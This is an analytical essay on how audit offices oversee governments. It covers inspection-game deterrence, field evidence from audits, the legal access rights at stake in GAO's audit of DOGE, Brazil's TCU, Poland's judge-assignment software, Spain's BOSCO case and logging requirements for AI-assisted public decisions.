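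Raising the penalty s from 30 to 90 leaves the abuse rate unchanged, because the overseer responds by cutting its checking rate to 10%. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about crime and policing in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989).

The more often checks fail, the more often the overseer has to check. When a is 0.5, the overseer has to check half the time. When a is 0.25, the overseer has to check every time, and below that the official gains from abuse even if the overseer checks everything. An agency that refuses to hand over records lowers a, and cheaper software can't make up for that. Automation can also raise the minimum a needed for deterrence, b ÷ (b + s), by making each abuse more rewarding. If one improper instruction to an AI system can now do what used to take the cooperation of many officials, and this raises b from 10 to 100, a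 check has to succeed at least 77% of the time to deter abuse.

The game also assumes that the overseer can check as often as it needs to. In the coverage example, AI cut coverage from 50% to 25%. With these payoffs, 25% is just enough if checks never miss an abuse. If one check in ten misses an abuse, the overseer needs about 28%, which is more than it can cover.

Real overseers may deter abuse more or less effectively than the one in the model. In their survey *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) show that an inspector does better by committing to a checking rate in advance. In this model, an audit office that credibly promised to check slightly more than 25% of the time would make abuse unprofitable, so a rational official would stop. A legal duty to audit a fixed share of cases comes close to such a promise. But legislators who don't want to embarrass their own party's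 president may place a low value on exposing abuse. If that value, v, fell to 20 while a check still cost 20, the overseer would never gain by checking. The model also leaves out wrongful accusations and honest mistakes. The threat of an audit reduces such mistakes only by making people more careful, because an official who overlooks a false citation in an AI draft hasn't weighed the penalty.

### What happened when governments audited more

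Field evidence suggests that more checking reduces abuse, but by less than one might expect from the tidy numbers above. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Randomly chosen villages learned before construction began that government auditors were certain to examine their project. In the others, the chance of an audit was about 4%. Engineers later dug into the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and Olken compared each road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent.

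Making an audit certain reduced missing spending by eight percentage points, from roughly 28% to 20%, which is a large improvement for one policy change. But a fifth of the money still went missing when everyone knew the auditors were coming, so in the inspection game either a or s must have been low. Olken's account of the audits fits this, because the auditors mostly found breaches of procedure, which seldom prove theft. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project jobs to their relatives, so some of the abuse may have changed form.

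Olken also tried a version of the fire alarm, inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money and handing out anonymous comment forms. On average, this made little difference to how much money went missing.

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. Some municipalities were drawn more than once, so *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares municipalities that had been audited before with others that had not. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely. The 8% is relative to the previous level of corruption, so the effect is much smaller than Olken's eight percentage points. Avis, Ferraz and Finan estimate that most of the reduction came from politicians expecting legal and other consequences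 outside elections.

Both studies concern human auditors, and neither tested AI. If AI halved the cost of an audit, a government could afford twice as many, and these results give some idea of what the extra audits would achieve.

Software can also help by choosing where auditors go. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, trained a model on the results of Brazil's lottery audits and on municipal budget accounts that the government already held. They then simulated a policy that sent auditors to the municipalities where the model predicted corruption. For the same number of audits, it would have found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the lottery. The lottery would have needed almost double the audit budget to find as many.

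However, nobody used these predictions to decide where to send auditors, and the simulation could not include mayors changing their behaviour. Some mayors would presumably move money elsewhere once they worked out which budget items attracted attention. The model's quality also depends on the lottery, which gave it examples from all kinds of municipalities. An audit office that abandoned random selection would soon be training its software only on the municipalities it already suspected. Keeping some audits random avoids this and means that any mayor could still be audited.

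### The hours that software does not save

How far AI can lower the cost of a check depends on how much of the work a person still has to do. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the need for human verification will become the main constraint on the whole economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most tasks.) In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience, so the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to verify keeps widening. They also expect the supply of capable verifiers to shrink as AI takes over the junior work that teaches people to judge results. If that is right, an audit office that automates its trainees' work will save money now but may be short of experienced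 auditors in ten years.

No measurements of auditing support this theory. Similar claims about rulemaking also lack data. Skerry, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, argues that verifying a rulemaking record built by AI would probably take longer than having experts build it, since reviewers must confirm every item and then look for whatever the AI left out. Ascher thinks properly supervising AI drafts could take about as much human judgment as ordinary rulemaking. Both base this partly on the errors of earlier models, and models have improved quickly. But if they are even partly right, much of the time an agency saves by using AI comes from skipping verification, and that work falls to the overseer.

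An overseer can use AI for some of that work. Software can confirm that a cited study exists, recalculate a cost estimate or compare a rule with the statute that authorises it. These checks take little effort because they have definite answers. There is no definite answer to whether an agency gave enough weight to a safety risk, and a second model's opinion on that question may not be independent of the first's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of many models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. An auditor who uses a rival model to check Gemini's draft will therefore miss more errors than the two models' separate error rates would suggest.

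People also have to deal with false alarms. In another invented case, an auditor's software screens a million files that include 100 abuses. It flags 90% of the abuses and wrongly flags 1% of the sound files, producing 10,089 flags, of which 90 are real. At an hour each, clearing them would keep about six people busy for a year, and more than 99% of the flagged files would contain nothing wrong. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the flags to about 1,090 and the work to less than eight months for one person. Improving the software to catch all 100 abuses would add ten discoveries but save no time.

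Even the worse version of this software finds far more abuses than a random sample would. An auditor who opened 10,089 files at random would expect to find one abuse rather than 90. False alarms are a reason to budget for people to clear them, because an office that buys the software without hiring anyone may end up with a long list of suspicions it can't act on.

Overseers who rely on outsiders to raise the alarm have less control over the number of false alarms. The developers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, used to pay people who reported security flaws in it. Their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that they stopped after a surge of poor AI-generated reports. More than 15% of reports had once been genuine, but in 2025 fewer than 5% were. AI also made it easy to find real faults, though even easier to submit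 false ones. Stenberg's *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) describes how a researcher with good AI tools sent in a long list of possible faults that same year, which led to about 50 fixes.

Public comments on regulations have the same weakness. SEJ reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposed rule. This makes it quicker to count many comments, but it does not establish that a real person holds the view. Skerry writes that Southern California's main air pollution authority received more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against a plan to phase out gas appliances, and then rejected the plan.

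## How far does a legal right to data take an auditor?

Software that can read every payment record is useless to an auditor who can't get the records. Most audit offices have an access right, a legal power to obtain an agency's records, data or systems. These rights differ in ways that matter more when auditors use software to read the records.

### What an access right contains

A law that creates an access right has to define which records it covers. The UK's National Audit Act 1983 gives the head of the National Audit Office access to documents he or she "may reasonably require". Other laws make exceptions for intelligence files or tax returns.

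The form of the data matters as much as its subject. An agency that pays a million claims can give its auditor all the claims, or just a table showing that 2% contained errors. With only the table, the auditor has to trust the agency's definition of an error, and no software can recover the individual claims.

A standing connection is also faster than a one-off request, because new records reach the auditor automatically and the auditor doesn't have to write a letter and wait. If an agency makes payments at a steady rate and sends over the year's data every 31 December, the average payment is six months old before the auditor's software sees it. With a daily feed, the auditor might catch a fraud while it is still going on. Suppose that obtaining records takes 60 days and analysing them takes 20. AI that did the analysis instantly would cut the total from 80 days to 60, but an agency that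 wanted to stall could easily add the 20 days back.

If an agency refuses to hand over data, someone has to be able to force it to. The 2007 Mexico Declaration of the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), to which most national audit offices belong, calls for "timely, unfettered, direct, and free access" to all the documents and information an audit office needs. But INTOSAI can't compel a government to meet that standard.

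### GAO's audit of DOGE

In 2025 and 2026, GAO and DOGE, President Trump's cost-cutting team, both had a right to access US government data. GAO's right came from a statute and DOGE's from an executive order.

The order of 20 January 2025 told agency heads to take all necessary steps to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to unclassified records, software and IT systems. It limited this instruction with the words "to the maximum extent consistent with law", which House Natural Resources Committee Democrats (2025) quoted in a letter asking GAO to investigate. In March 2025 GAO began to examine what DOGE's teams could do inside the systems of six agencies, and whether the teams followed the agencies' security rules.

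The audit took 18 months, and the temporary organisation at the centre of DOGE had closed by the time GAO published its findings in *DOGE* (2026). Four of the six agencies reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, which held contracts, grants, personnel files and financial records. GAO could not establish how far that access went, including whether team members could view personal information or change data. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer GAO's questions about which systems DOGE could use, although the Veterans Affairs secretary had announced in February 2025 that DOGE representatives were reviewing contracts at the department.

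The table combines GAO's summary with details from Bracken's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026) and a Bureaucracy Times blog post, *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (2026).

| Agency | What it gave GAO | Why it withheld the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Levels of access to eight systems; proof that six team members had a privacy briefing and four had security training | Lawsuits or the nature of the information; burden on its operations |
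| Department of Education | Partial details of access; security rules signed by five of six team members | Lawsuits; confidentiality of team members' personal information |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Partial details of access; some training and background-check records | GAO's authority; lawsuits; legally protected information |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial details of access; nothing on safeguards | GAO's authority |
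| Small Business Administration | Nothing on access or safeguards | No reason given |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Nothing on access or safeguards | No reason given |

The agencies that disputed GAO's authority were therefore different from the ones that stayed silent. DiMolfetta (2026) confirms two such challenges in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*. NOAA's top lawyer objected that GAO could not audit the agency at the request of a ranking member, the most senior minority-party member of a congressional committee. The SEC similarly argued that only a committee or its chair may request an audit, according to Bureaucracy Times.

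This objection looks weak. The provision of federal law that tells GAO to evaluate programmes when a committee requests it also lets the comptroller general, who heads GAO, start an evaluation without a request. If the objection were right, the president's own party would have decided whether GAO could look at DOGE, because Republicans chaired the committees throughout the audit.

GAO also rejected the agencies' other reasons. Bracken reports that it replied that lawsuits and sensitive information do not reduce its legal right of access, and that the same agencies had given it such information for earlier cybersecurity audits.

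A seventh agency, the Department of Health and Human Services, was more forthcoming. It gave GAO documents and written answers but refused to supply screenshots or walk auditors through its systems, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald as *Agencies won't hand over records for an investigation*. GAO therefore had the department's description of DOGE's access but no way to corroborate it. A Democratic congressman, Bobby Scott, wrote that the department was worried that what it told GAO might not match what it had told the courts. An auditor would want to find any such mismatch. The department said it had been responsive and had provided extensive information.

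These refusals don't show that agencies generally shut GAO out. For an August 2026 report on DOGE's staff, GAO asked 25 agencies for information. Nine supplied it, six replied that nobody there met GAO's criteria, and ten had not provided it by late July. In an interview for NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026), GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, said GAO was still getting what it needed for most of its work. She had also told staff of "some outright denials", including for records that agencies used to provide without trouble. GAO does not count how many of its audits run into such problems, so it is hard to tell how unusual the DOGE case is.

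Earlier administrations also delayed audits. Under President Biden, the Department of Education was slow to give GAO information about its troubled new student financial aid form, and GAO had to ask members of Congress to intervene. GAO then exposed errors that had contributed to 432,000 fewer people applying. The information came late, but GAO got enough of it to reach findings while they could still be useful.

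When an agency provides no information, GAO relies on public sources. It based a report on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau largely on court filings, official notices and press releases. The federal personnel office provided none of the documents GAO requested for another report, so GAO analysed public workforce data. AI is good at this sort of work and could make such reports quicker and more thorough. But they can cover only what the government has published or been forced to disclose in a lawsuit.

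### What GAO found when agencies let it look

GAO got further at two other agencies. In April 2026 it published two reports titled *Department of Government Efficiency*, one on the Treasury's payment systems and one on the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions.

Most federal agencies send their payments through the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service. GAO's auditors read the requests for DOGE's access to the bureau's systems, then examined the accounts and compared the access managers had approved with the access each account actually had. They also reviewed logs of the accounts' activity.

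GAO established that one DOGE employee could view, copy and print data from three payment systems. For about a day, the bureau had also mistakenly given the employee the power to change data in one of them, including payment amounts. GAO found no sign that the employee had used this power. But the employee had sent unencrypted payment information to another agency's DOGE team without approval. The bureau had fully implemented five of the 14 security controls that GAO tested.

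GAO learned much less about a second employee, who had what the bureau called "over the shoulder" access. This person asked bureau staff to open a payment system and watched the screen. The logs did not link those sessions to the person watching, so the bureau could not list which systems the employee had seen. GAO tried to contact the employee but had received no reply when it published the report.

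GAO's report on the labor board was more reassuring. Two DOGE staff had asked for access to seven personnel systems, but they never collected the laptops they needed. GAO checked the logs and found no sign-ins between 16 April and 25 July 2025. But it could not confirm what access the accounts would have given them, because the board had deleted the accounts before the auditors asked to see them.

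In the most serious allegation at the board, an employee told Congress that DOGE staff arrived in March 2025 and unlawfully entered the board's case files. GAO left those earlier weeks to the board's inspector general, who was already investigating, so GAO's finding neither supports nor undermines the allegation.

Direct observation let GAO clear DOGE of something at one agency and identify a specific breach at the other, but it did not make the audit quick or effective. The Treasury employee with direct access left in February 2025, after working there for 16 days and nearly 15 months before the report came out. By September 2026 the bureau had carried out none of GAO's six recommendations.

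DOGE could enforce its access faster than GAO, which can't remove an official who turns its auditors away. Government Executive reported that a top Treasury official who refused to let DOGE staff into the payment systems was eventually pushed out.

### Suing for the records

GAO can go to court instead, under section 716 of title 31 of the US Code. The comptroller general first writes to the head of the agency, stating the legal authority and reason for the request. The agency has 20 days to respond and must describe what it is withholding and why. If GAO still can't inspect the record, the comptroller general may file a report with the president, the White House budget director, the attorney general, the agency head and Congress. After another 20 days, GAO may sue in the federal district court in Washington. The quickest route to a lawsuit therefore takes about 40 days.

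GAO cannot take every refusal to court. The same section bars it from suing over activities the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and over records that another statute exempts. The president or the budget director can also block a suit by certifying that a record falls within certain exemptions to the public-records law and that releasing it could substantially impair the government's operations. The budget director runs OMB, which GAO officials named in May 2026 as one of the least cooperative agencies, according to NOTUS.

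GAO tested the procedure against Vice President Dick Cheney. According to GAO's chronology, two ranking House Democrats asked GAO on 19 April 2001 for facts about an energy policy task force that Cheney chaired. Cheney refused to hand over the information, and GAO sued in 2002. FindLaw quotes the comptroller general, David Walker, as saying that giving up could lead to "a pattern of records access denials".

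In December 2002 Judge John Bates dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. A plaintiff in a US federal court needs standing, meaning a concrete injury of its own. Bates held that Walker had suffered no such injury, either personally or as an agent of Congress. He noted that neither a chamber of Congress nor a committee had subpoenaed the information or authorised the suit. He was also reluctant to settle the kind of dispute between two branches that courts had historically avoided.

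A critique written soon afterwards, *Flaws in the District Court Decision in GAO's Lawsuit*, argued that by this reasoning the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not sue to enforce environmental laws either, since that interest is just as institutional as GAO's. The comparison has some force, but the EPA sues polluters on the executive's behalf, whereas GAO was asking a judge to order the vice president to answer to Congress's auditor, so Bates's worry about settling disputes between the branches applies only to GAO's kind of case.

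GAO announced in February 2003 that it would not appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* warned that the decision could significantly limit GAO's leverage over the executive. An agency that expects GAO to lose in court, or never to sue, has less reason to hand over embarrassing records.

Congress tried to strengthen GAO's position in court with the GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017, which authorises the comptroller general to sue for records and requires courts to recognise that authority. This addresses Bates's point that Congress had not authorised the suit. But the Constitution requires a plaintiff to show an injury, and Congress can't change that by statute, so GAO might still lose.

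GAO understandably prefers to negotiate. At the May meeting, its leaders advised staff to consider narrowing their requests when an agency resists, to keep track of missed deadlines, and to bring in supervisors or members of Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren told NOTUS that Congress should start issuing subpoenas. Committees can issue them, but the majority party normally controls that decision.

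### What "all records" meant for inspectors general

Inspectors general should have had an easier time getting data, because they work inside the departments they audit. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave them access to "all records" available to their agency, and for three decades that wording seemed clear.

In 2010 lawyers at the Federal Bureau of Investigation began to argue that statutes restricting access to grand jury testimony, wiretap recordings and consumer credit reports applied to the Justice Department's inspector general as well. Senior department officials usually approved disclosure in the end, but the inspector general had to wait for permission from the people under review.

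The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, largely agreed with the FBI in July 2015. It concluded that the inspector general could see such material for many investigations, particularly those connected with law enforcement, but not for all of them, because the words "all records" did not override the narrower privacy laws.

Congress reversed this in the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016. Inspectors general now have a right to all records despite any other law, unless Congress has expressly limited their access. The dispute had lasted six years, even though both sides worked for the same department and the original statute was very broad. A legislature that wants auditors to run software across whole databases should specify which law takes precedence when an access right conflicts with a secrecy law, because otherwise an agency's lawyers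 will decide first.

### Brazil's audit court

Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (TCU) has stronger powers than GAO. Despite its name, it is an audit office that assists Congress and is not part of the judiciary. Its 1992 governing law forbids agencies to withhold any document or information from its audits on any pretext. If an agency withholds something, the TCU sets a deadline for handing it over and can then fine the official responsible. It can also order the temporary removal of an official who seems likely to obstruct an audit. It doesn't need a judge's approval first, although officials can challenge its orders in court.

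The TCU also keeps a standing collection of government databases that its auditors can search together, so they don't have to write a new request for every audit. Software can also analyze this data. One of the TCU's tools, Alice, reads federal purchasing notices as agencies publish them and emails auditors about possible problems, such as terms that restrict competition. Brazil's anti-corruption ministry developed Alice, and the TCU later adopted it. By combining purchasing records with company records, auditors can also look for supposedly rival bidders that have the same owners.

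The main benefit is timing. Because the TCU can suspend a tender, a warning before the agency signs the contract may prevent a loss. GAO's Treasury report could only describe what had happened the year before. The comparison slightly favors Brazil, since purchasing notices are public and far less sensitive than DOGE's permissions inside a payment system. Alice would work nearly as well for an audit office with weaker legal powers if the government published its tenders in a consistent format. The searches that join several databases depend more on the TCU's access to data.

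Even the TCU has not obtained all the data it sought. In 2007 Brazil's Supreme Court held that the TCU could not require the central bank to hand over data protected by bank secrecy. In 2015, however, it ruled for the TCU in a dispute with the state development bank, BNDES, over loans to the meat company JBS. The judges reasoned that secrecy could not prevent the TCU from examining how public money was used.

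The dispute over tax data lasted longer. Brazil's tax authority refused to give auditors information covered by taxpayer secrecy, which made it hard for them to examine how well the authority itself worked. A presidential decree in January 2020 allowed the authority to share protected data with the TCU under certain conditions, but a later president could revoke the decree.

### Privacy and security

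There are good reasons not to give auditors access to all government data. An audit office that held copies of everyone's tax, health and benefit records would know more about most citizens than any single department does. Hackers could get all of those records by breaching one office. A government that put a loyalist in charge of the office could use this data to monitor citizens, and AI would make the records far easier to search.

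Many people objected to DOGE's access because it was broad and hasty, with too few safeguards, and the unencrypted payment data at the Treasury supports their objection. An auditor with the same access and habits could do the same damage.

The Privacy Act of 1974 expressly permits US agencies to disclose personal records to GAO for its work, and GAO must keep them as confidential as the head of the agency would have to. The rules for tax returns are stricter and give very few people access. The 1999 edition of the US Code requires the comptroller general to designate by name each employee who may see information that identifies a taxpayer, update the list at least every six months, and send it to several congressional committees and the tax service.

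Auditors can often manage without the most sensitive data. To learn whether DOGE staff could alter student loan records, GAO needed to see their account permissions but had little need for borrowers' files. The personal information the Department of Education was reluctant to hand over was about members of its DOGE team. They have privacy interests too, but training records and signed security rules are not very sensitive, and GAO had offered to protect such records.

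When an audit requires millions of personal files, the auditor can run a program on the agency's computers and take away only the results, such as an error rate and a list of suspicious cases. This avoids creating a second copy that hackers could steal. But the agency can then see what the auditor is searching for, and it controls the computers that produce the results. The arrangement therefore suits a routine check of benefit payments better than an inquiry into whether senior officials are hiding something.

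Privacy is therefore a strong argument against a permanent, searchable copy of everything, but a weak one against letting a few named auditors look at a screen. The six agencies in GAO's audit were mostly resisting the more modest kind of request. Still, someone should record what auditors see, even when they only look over an official's shoulder, as the DOGE employee did at the Treasury.

### Opaque systems inside secret programmes

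Access rights are weakest in national security. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes national security AI as a "double black box". As Rozenshtein explains her idea, official secrecy hides a programme from outsiders, and the AI inside it is so complex that even its designers cannot fully explain its decisions. Congress depends on the executive to tell it about such programmes, and courts often accept the government's claim that the details must stay secret.

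A legal right to data can overcome secrecy, if it covers the programme in question, but it doesn't make an AI model understandable. Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to choose people for surveillance. A legislator may not know that the model exists. If a committee finds out and sends staff with security clearances, they may find billions of parameters and a list of names, with no reason given for any of them.

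Rozenshtein concludes that the combination makes Congress's usual checks ineffective, and adds that cyber operations and autonomous weapons can act within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to oversee. That goes too far, because auditors who can run the model can test it without understanding its parameters. They can give it past cases where the truth is now known and count how often it flags innocent people. They can also change one detail in a file, such as a person's nationality, and see whether the answer changes. Speed is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because legislators seldom approve individual operations anyway. They can examine the rules before the system is used and its results afterwards.

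These tests have limits. Intelligence agencies often never learn whether a person they watched was dangerous, so auditors may have few known answers to test against. A model can also perform well on an auditor's examples and badly on cases nobody thought to include. But with enough access, auditors could measure much of what matters about an opaque system.

Getting that access is the harder part. Section 716 prevents GAO from suing over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence, so GAO lacks its strongest legal remedy in the area where outsiders know least. The congressional intelligence committees have their own right to information about secret programmes and can withhold money from an agency that refuses to inform them. But they would have to know about a model before they could ask to test it, and they would usually learn of it from the agency that runs it.

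## Who controls the systems being audited, and the records they keep?

An auditor with the right to see every record an agency holds may still have little to check, because the agency's systems may never have recorded the important facts or may have deleted them. When GAO examined the Treasury's payment systems, the logs did not show which sessions a DOGE employee had watched over a colleague's shoulder.

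An audit log is a computer system's record of who did what in it, and when. The agency, or the company that supplies its software, usually decides what goes into the log, how long to keep it and which version of an AI model to run. Some short retention periods have a good purpose, such as protecting privacy, but they also limit what an auditor can find out. The US Department of Transportation has a seven-day limit on keeping prompts and outputs, so an auditor who arrives a month later can see how AI contributed to a rule only if an employee saved that material as official records.

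### Reconstructing one decision

Imagine that a benefits agency uses a language model to recommend whether to grant disability claims, and an official signs each decision. The agency refuses a claim in March, the claimant complains, and an auditor opens the case in November.

The auditor needs the inputs the system used, which are the claimant's file as it stood in March and any data drawn from other databases. If the tax office has since corrected the claimant's income, the November file may make a reasonable refusal look unjustified, or may no longer show the error that caused a bad one.

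The auditor also needs the instructions the agency gave the model with each file. Adding one sentence that tells the model to treat a missing doctor's letter as grounds for refusal could change thousands of outcomes without anyone changing the law or the model. If an agency stores its instructions as an ordinary software setting, each edit will overwrite the old text.

A supplier can update a closed model while keeping the same product name, so the log also has to identify the exact version and its settings. If the supplier has retired that version, nobody can run it again. Auditors need to rerun cases because language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same file can produce different recommendations. If 97 of 100 reruns recommend refusal, the system was working as the agency had set it up. If only 55 do, the auditor has found a serious problem, because the claimant's result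 was close to a coin toss.

The log should keep the model's original, unedited output. Caputo warns that a model's stated reasons may not be what drove its answer, and may even cite evidence that isn't in the file. An auditor can look up each citation, then change the fact that supposedly decided the case and rerun the model to see whether the recommendation changes.

A record of the changes officials make to a system's recommendations shows whether they made the decisions themselves. Caputo suggests checking how often reviewers reject the recommendations and how quickly they approve them. An official who signs 400 refusals in an hour has spent an average of nine seconds on each. If the log records only signatures, all 400 will look like human decisions.

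Finally, the auditor needs proof that nobody has altered the log. A standard method uses a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The system calculates a fingerprint for each new entry, e, from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

fₙ = H(fₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later fingerprint. An agency that controls the whole log could still rewrite an entry and recalculate the fingerprints, so it should send the latest one to the audit office every day. The fingerprint is about 64 characters and reveals nothing useful about any claimant, so privacy is a poor reason to refuse to send it.

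This method can't show that an entry was true in the first place, or that the system logged every decision. To check for missing entries, the auditor can compare the log with a record the agency could not easily leave out. If the agency posted 50,000 refusal letters and the log contains 49,200 refusals, 800 refusals are unaccounted for.

### Poland's lottery for judges

Two European disputes show how hard it can be to get a government to explain software, even when it is much simpler than a language model. Both concern programs that follow written rules and contain no trained AI model, which made them technically easier for outsiders to examine.

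Poland's justice ministry runs SLPS, a program that randomly assigns court cases to judges. Random assignment is meant to stop anyone from choosing a friendly judge, and a justice minister may have more reason than most to try. The ministry at first resisted disclosing how the program worked, so outsiders had to trust that the assignments were fair.

According to a technical description, *Algorytm losowania utworzony na podstawie dokumentacji analitycznej* (2021), the program that assigns cases to judges first forms a pool of roughly those with the lightest loads. A hardware random number generator then picks one judge from the pool, and the program adds the new case to that judge's load. If someone set the pool size to one, the random number would not affect the choice. An auditor therefore has to see the pool size, the list of available judges and their recorded workloads, as well as the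 random draw.

The ministry now discloses much more. In a March 2025 letter to the speaker of parliament, deputy justice minister Mazur (2025) said that the algorithm was public and that anyone could look up a draw's report by case number. The ministry has also published the reports in bulk since October 2024.

These records helped answer an accusation of rigging. In February 2025 a claim spread that only one judge had taken part in the draw for a case about the ministry's own Justice Fund. Within three days the Warsaw court denied this and published the report on the draw, stating that it had covered all the court's first-instance judges except those who were exempt or not receiving new cases. Mazur thought the confusion came from a separate report on the draw for lay judges.

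Bulk data also lets outsiders look for patterns. Suppose a court has 20 judges, each equally likely to be assigned any case, and one judge gets six of the court's 20 most politically sensitive cases. If each case were assigned independently, a particular judge would get at least six about once in 3,000 times, and some judge among the 20 would do so about once in 150. Such a result would justify an investigation but would not prove rigging.

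In November 2025, Mazur (2025) listed nine software faults found since December 2023 and the version that fixed each. He said none was critical, but that errors in the program's first year had seriously affected assignments. One recent fault would have let a user reduce a three-judge panel to a single judge by following a particular series of steps, though the ministry knew of no court where this had happened.

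Another fault left out absent judges when a court divided up a caseload. Mazur wrote that the ministry fixed it within a month, but dated the repair to July 2025. According to Ministerstwo Sprawiedliwości's *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2025), the ministry's technical description, the faulty version 1.17 went into use in June 2024. The ministry's description of version 1.18 dates that release to June 2025. A reader can use these dated version records to correct the minister's letter. The repair came in version 1.17.1, between those two releases, so it almost certainly dates from July 2024, and the fault lasted one month rather than thirteen.

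However, the published descriptions may lag behind the software. The description of version 1.17 is dated almost ten months after that version went into use. SLPS itself also generates the report of each draw, so the report can't prove that the program on the ministry's servers matches the published description. To establish that, someone would have to inspect the source code and check that the running program was built from it. The ministry commissioned a security audit that included the source code and was due to end on 10 January 2026. It is unclear what the auditors found.

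### Spain's electricity discount

In Spain, electricity companies use government software called BOSCO to check who qualifies for a discount for vulnerable households. When the government tightened the rules, existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018. About 1.5 million were approved, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme, according to *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), an article by FSFE, which campaigns for free software. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* reports that half a million people who may have been eligible were refused.

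Those numbers don't show how much of the problem lay in the software. *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), by Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies, also blamed the complicated application process. But individual cases pointed to errors. FSFE describes a retired widow whom BOSCO automatically rejected, even though she qualified regardless of her income.

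Civio asked for the program's documentation and source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council told the ministry to release the technical specification and test results but let it keep the code secret. In 2019 Civio revealed significant errors that had kept eligible people from getting the discount. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* explains that the organization still needed the code to find out whether there were other errors.

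Two courts then ruled for the government, for reasons set out in Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that later overturned their decisions. A government technology official had warned that attackers could study the code for an unknown weakness and use it to reach tax and social security databases, or data on applicants' disabilities and experience of domestic violence. The National High Court also thought people didn't need the code to hold the government to account, because BOSCO was only a tool and the courts could still review the legality of each decision.

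This second argument is more interesting because governments could make it about almost any AI system. According to Civio (2025), the Supreme Court considered two facts that weaken it. BOSCO gives no reasons for its answers, so a rejected applicant may not know what to challenge. An error in the program also has a "multiplier effect", denying the discount to thousands of people, whereas a clerk's mistake might affect one.

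On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code. It accepted that disclosure could create security risks but said designers can generally foresee them and strengthen the software. The lower courts had taken the experts' warnings at face value, and by their logic nobody could ever obtain the source code of any government program. The code contains no personal data about applicants.

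The judges gave less weight to the government's intellectual property because the government owned BOSCO and did not sell it. This reasoning may be less helpful to someone investigating a closed AI model, because a company owns the model and earns money from it.

Civio still did not have the code at the end of 2025, and it is unclear whether the ministry has handed it over since. By August 2026, Civio was preparing to use the judgment to request other algorithms, including some used in social security and public employment services (Vink 2026, *Hidden automated decisions for social services*).

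Even with the complete code, Civio might not learn why BOSCO rejected the widow. If the ministry has changed the program since 2018, Civio would need the version that was running then, along with the data BOSCO received about her. But the code would let Civio compare the program's rules with the law, and it could find errors that no applicant has noticed.

FSFE notes that the ruling sets a precedent only in Spain. A 2016 French law requires the government to release source code in certain circumstances, but French courts have sometimes blocked access. In the Netherlands, a volunteer who wanted the code of an app for watching parliamentary debates lost in court.

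### Making agencies document their models

Civio had to fight for records on BOSCO after the government had put the system into use. Caputo wants US agencies to create the necessary records from the start. US courts generally review an agency's decision using its administrative record (the file of evidence, alternatives and reasons behind it). Caputo would add a "Model and System Dossier" to that file whenever an agency adopts an AI system that it will rely on to make rules or decide cases.

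| Part of the dossier | What the agency would document |
|---|---|
| Role | What the system does, whether its answer is advice or final, and how often human reviewers use their discretion |
| Data | Where the training and operating data come from, and known gaps |
| Performance | Accuracy, consistency and error rates, including differences between groups of people |
| Stress tests | Attempts to make the system fail, the weaknesses they exposed and what the agency did about them |
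| Monitoring | How the agency will notice declining performance, and what triggers a review |
| Explanations | What the agency can reconstruct about the reasoning behind a decision |
| Change log | Every retraining or change of data or processing, with the reason |
| Responsibility | Which officials own the system and can authorise changes |
| Supplier limits | Audit rights, access to data, and anything the supplier keeps secret |

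Agencies would write a longer dossier for a system that recommends refusing disability benefits than for one that sorts the post. People affected by a decision could challenge it in court by showing that the dossier was inadequate, for example because the agency had ignored a known weakness.

The dossier describes a system, though, and an auditor often has to explain a single decision. In the disability case, it would show which model the agency used in March and how often that model made mistakes, but not what was in the claimant's file. Caputo would also have agencies state what they can reconstruct, but he wouldn't require them to be able to reconstruct everything. A law based on his proposal should therefore also require logs of individual cases.

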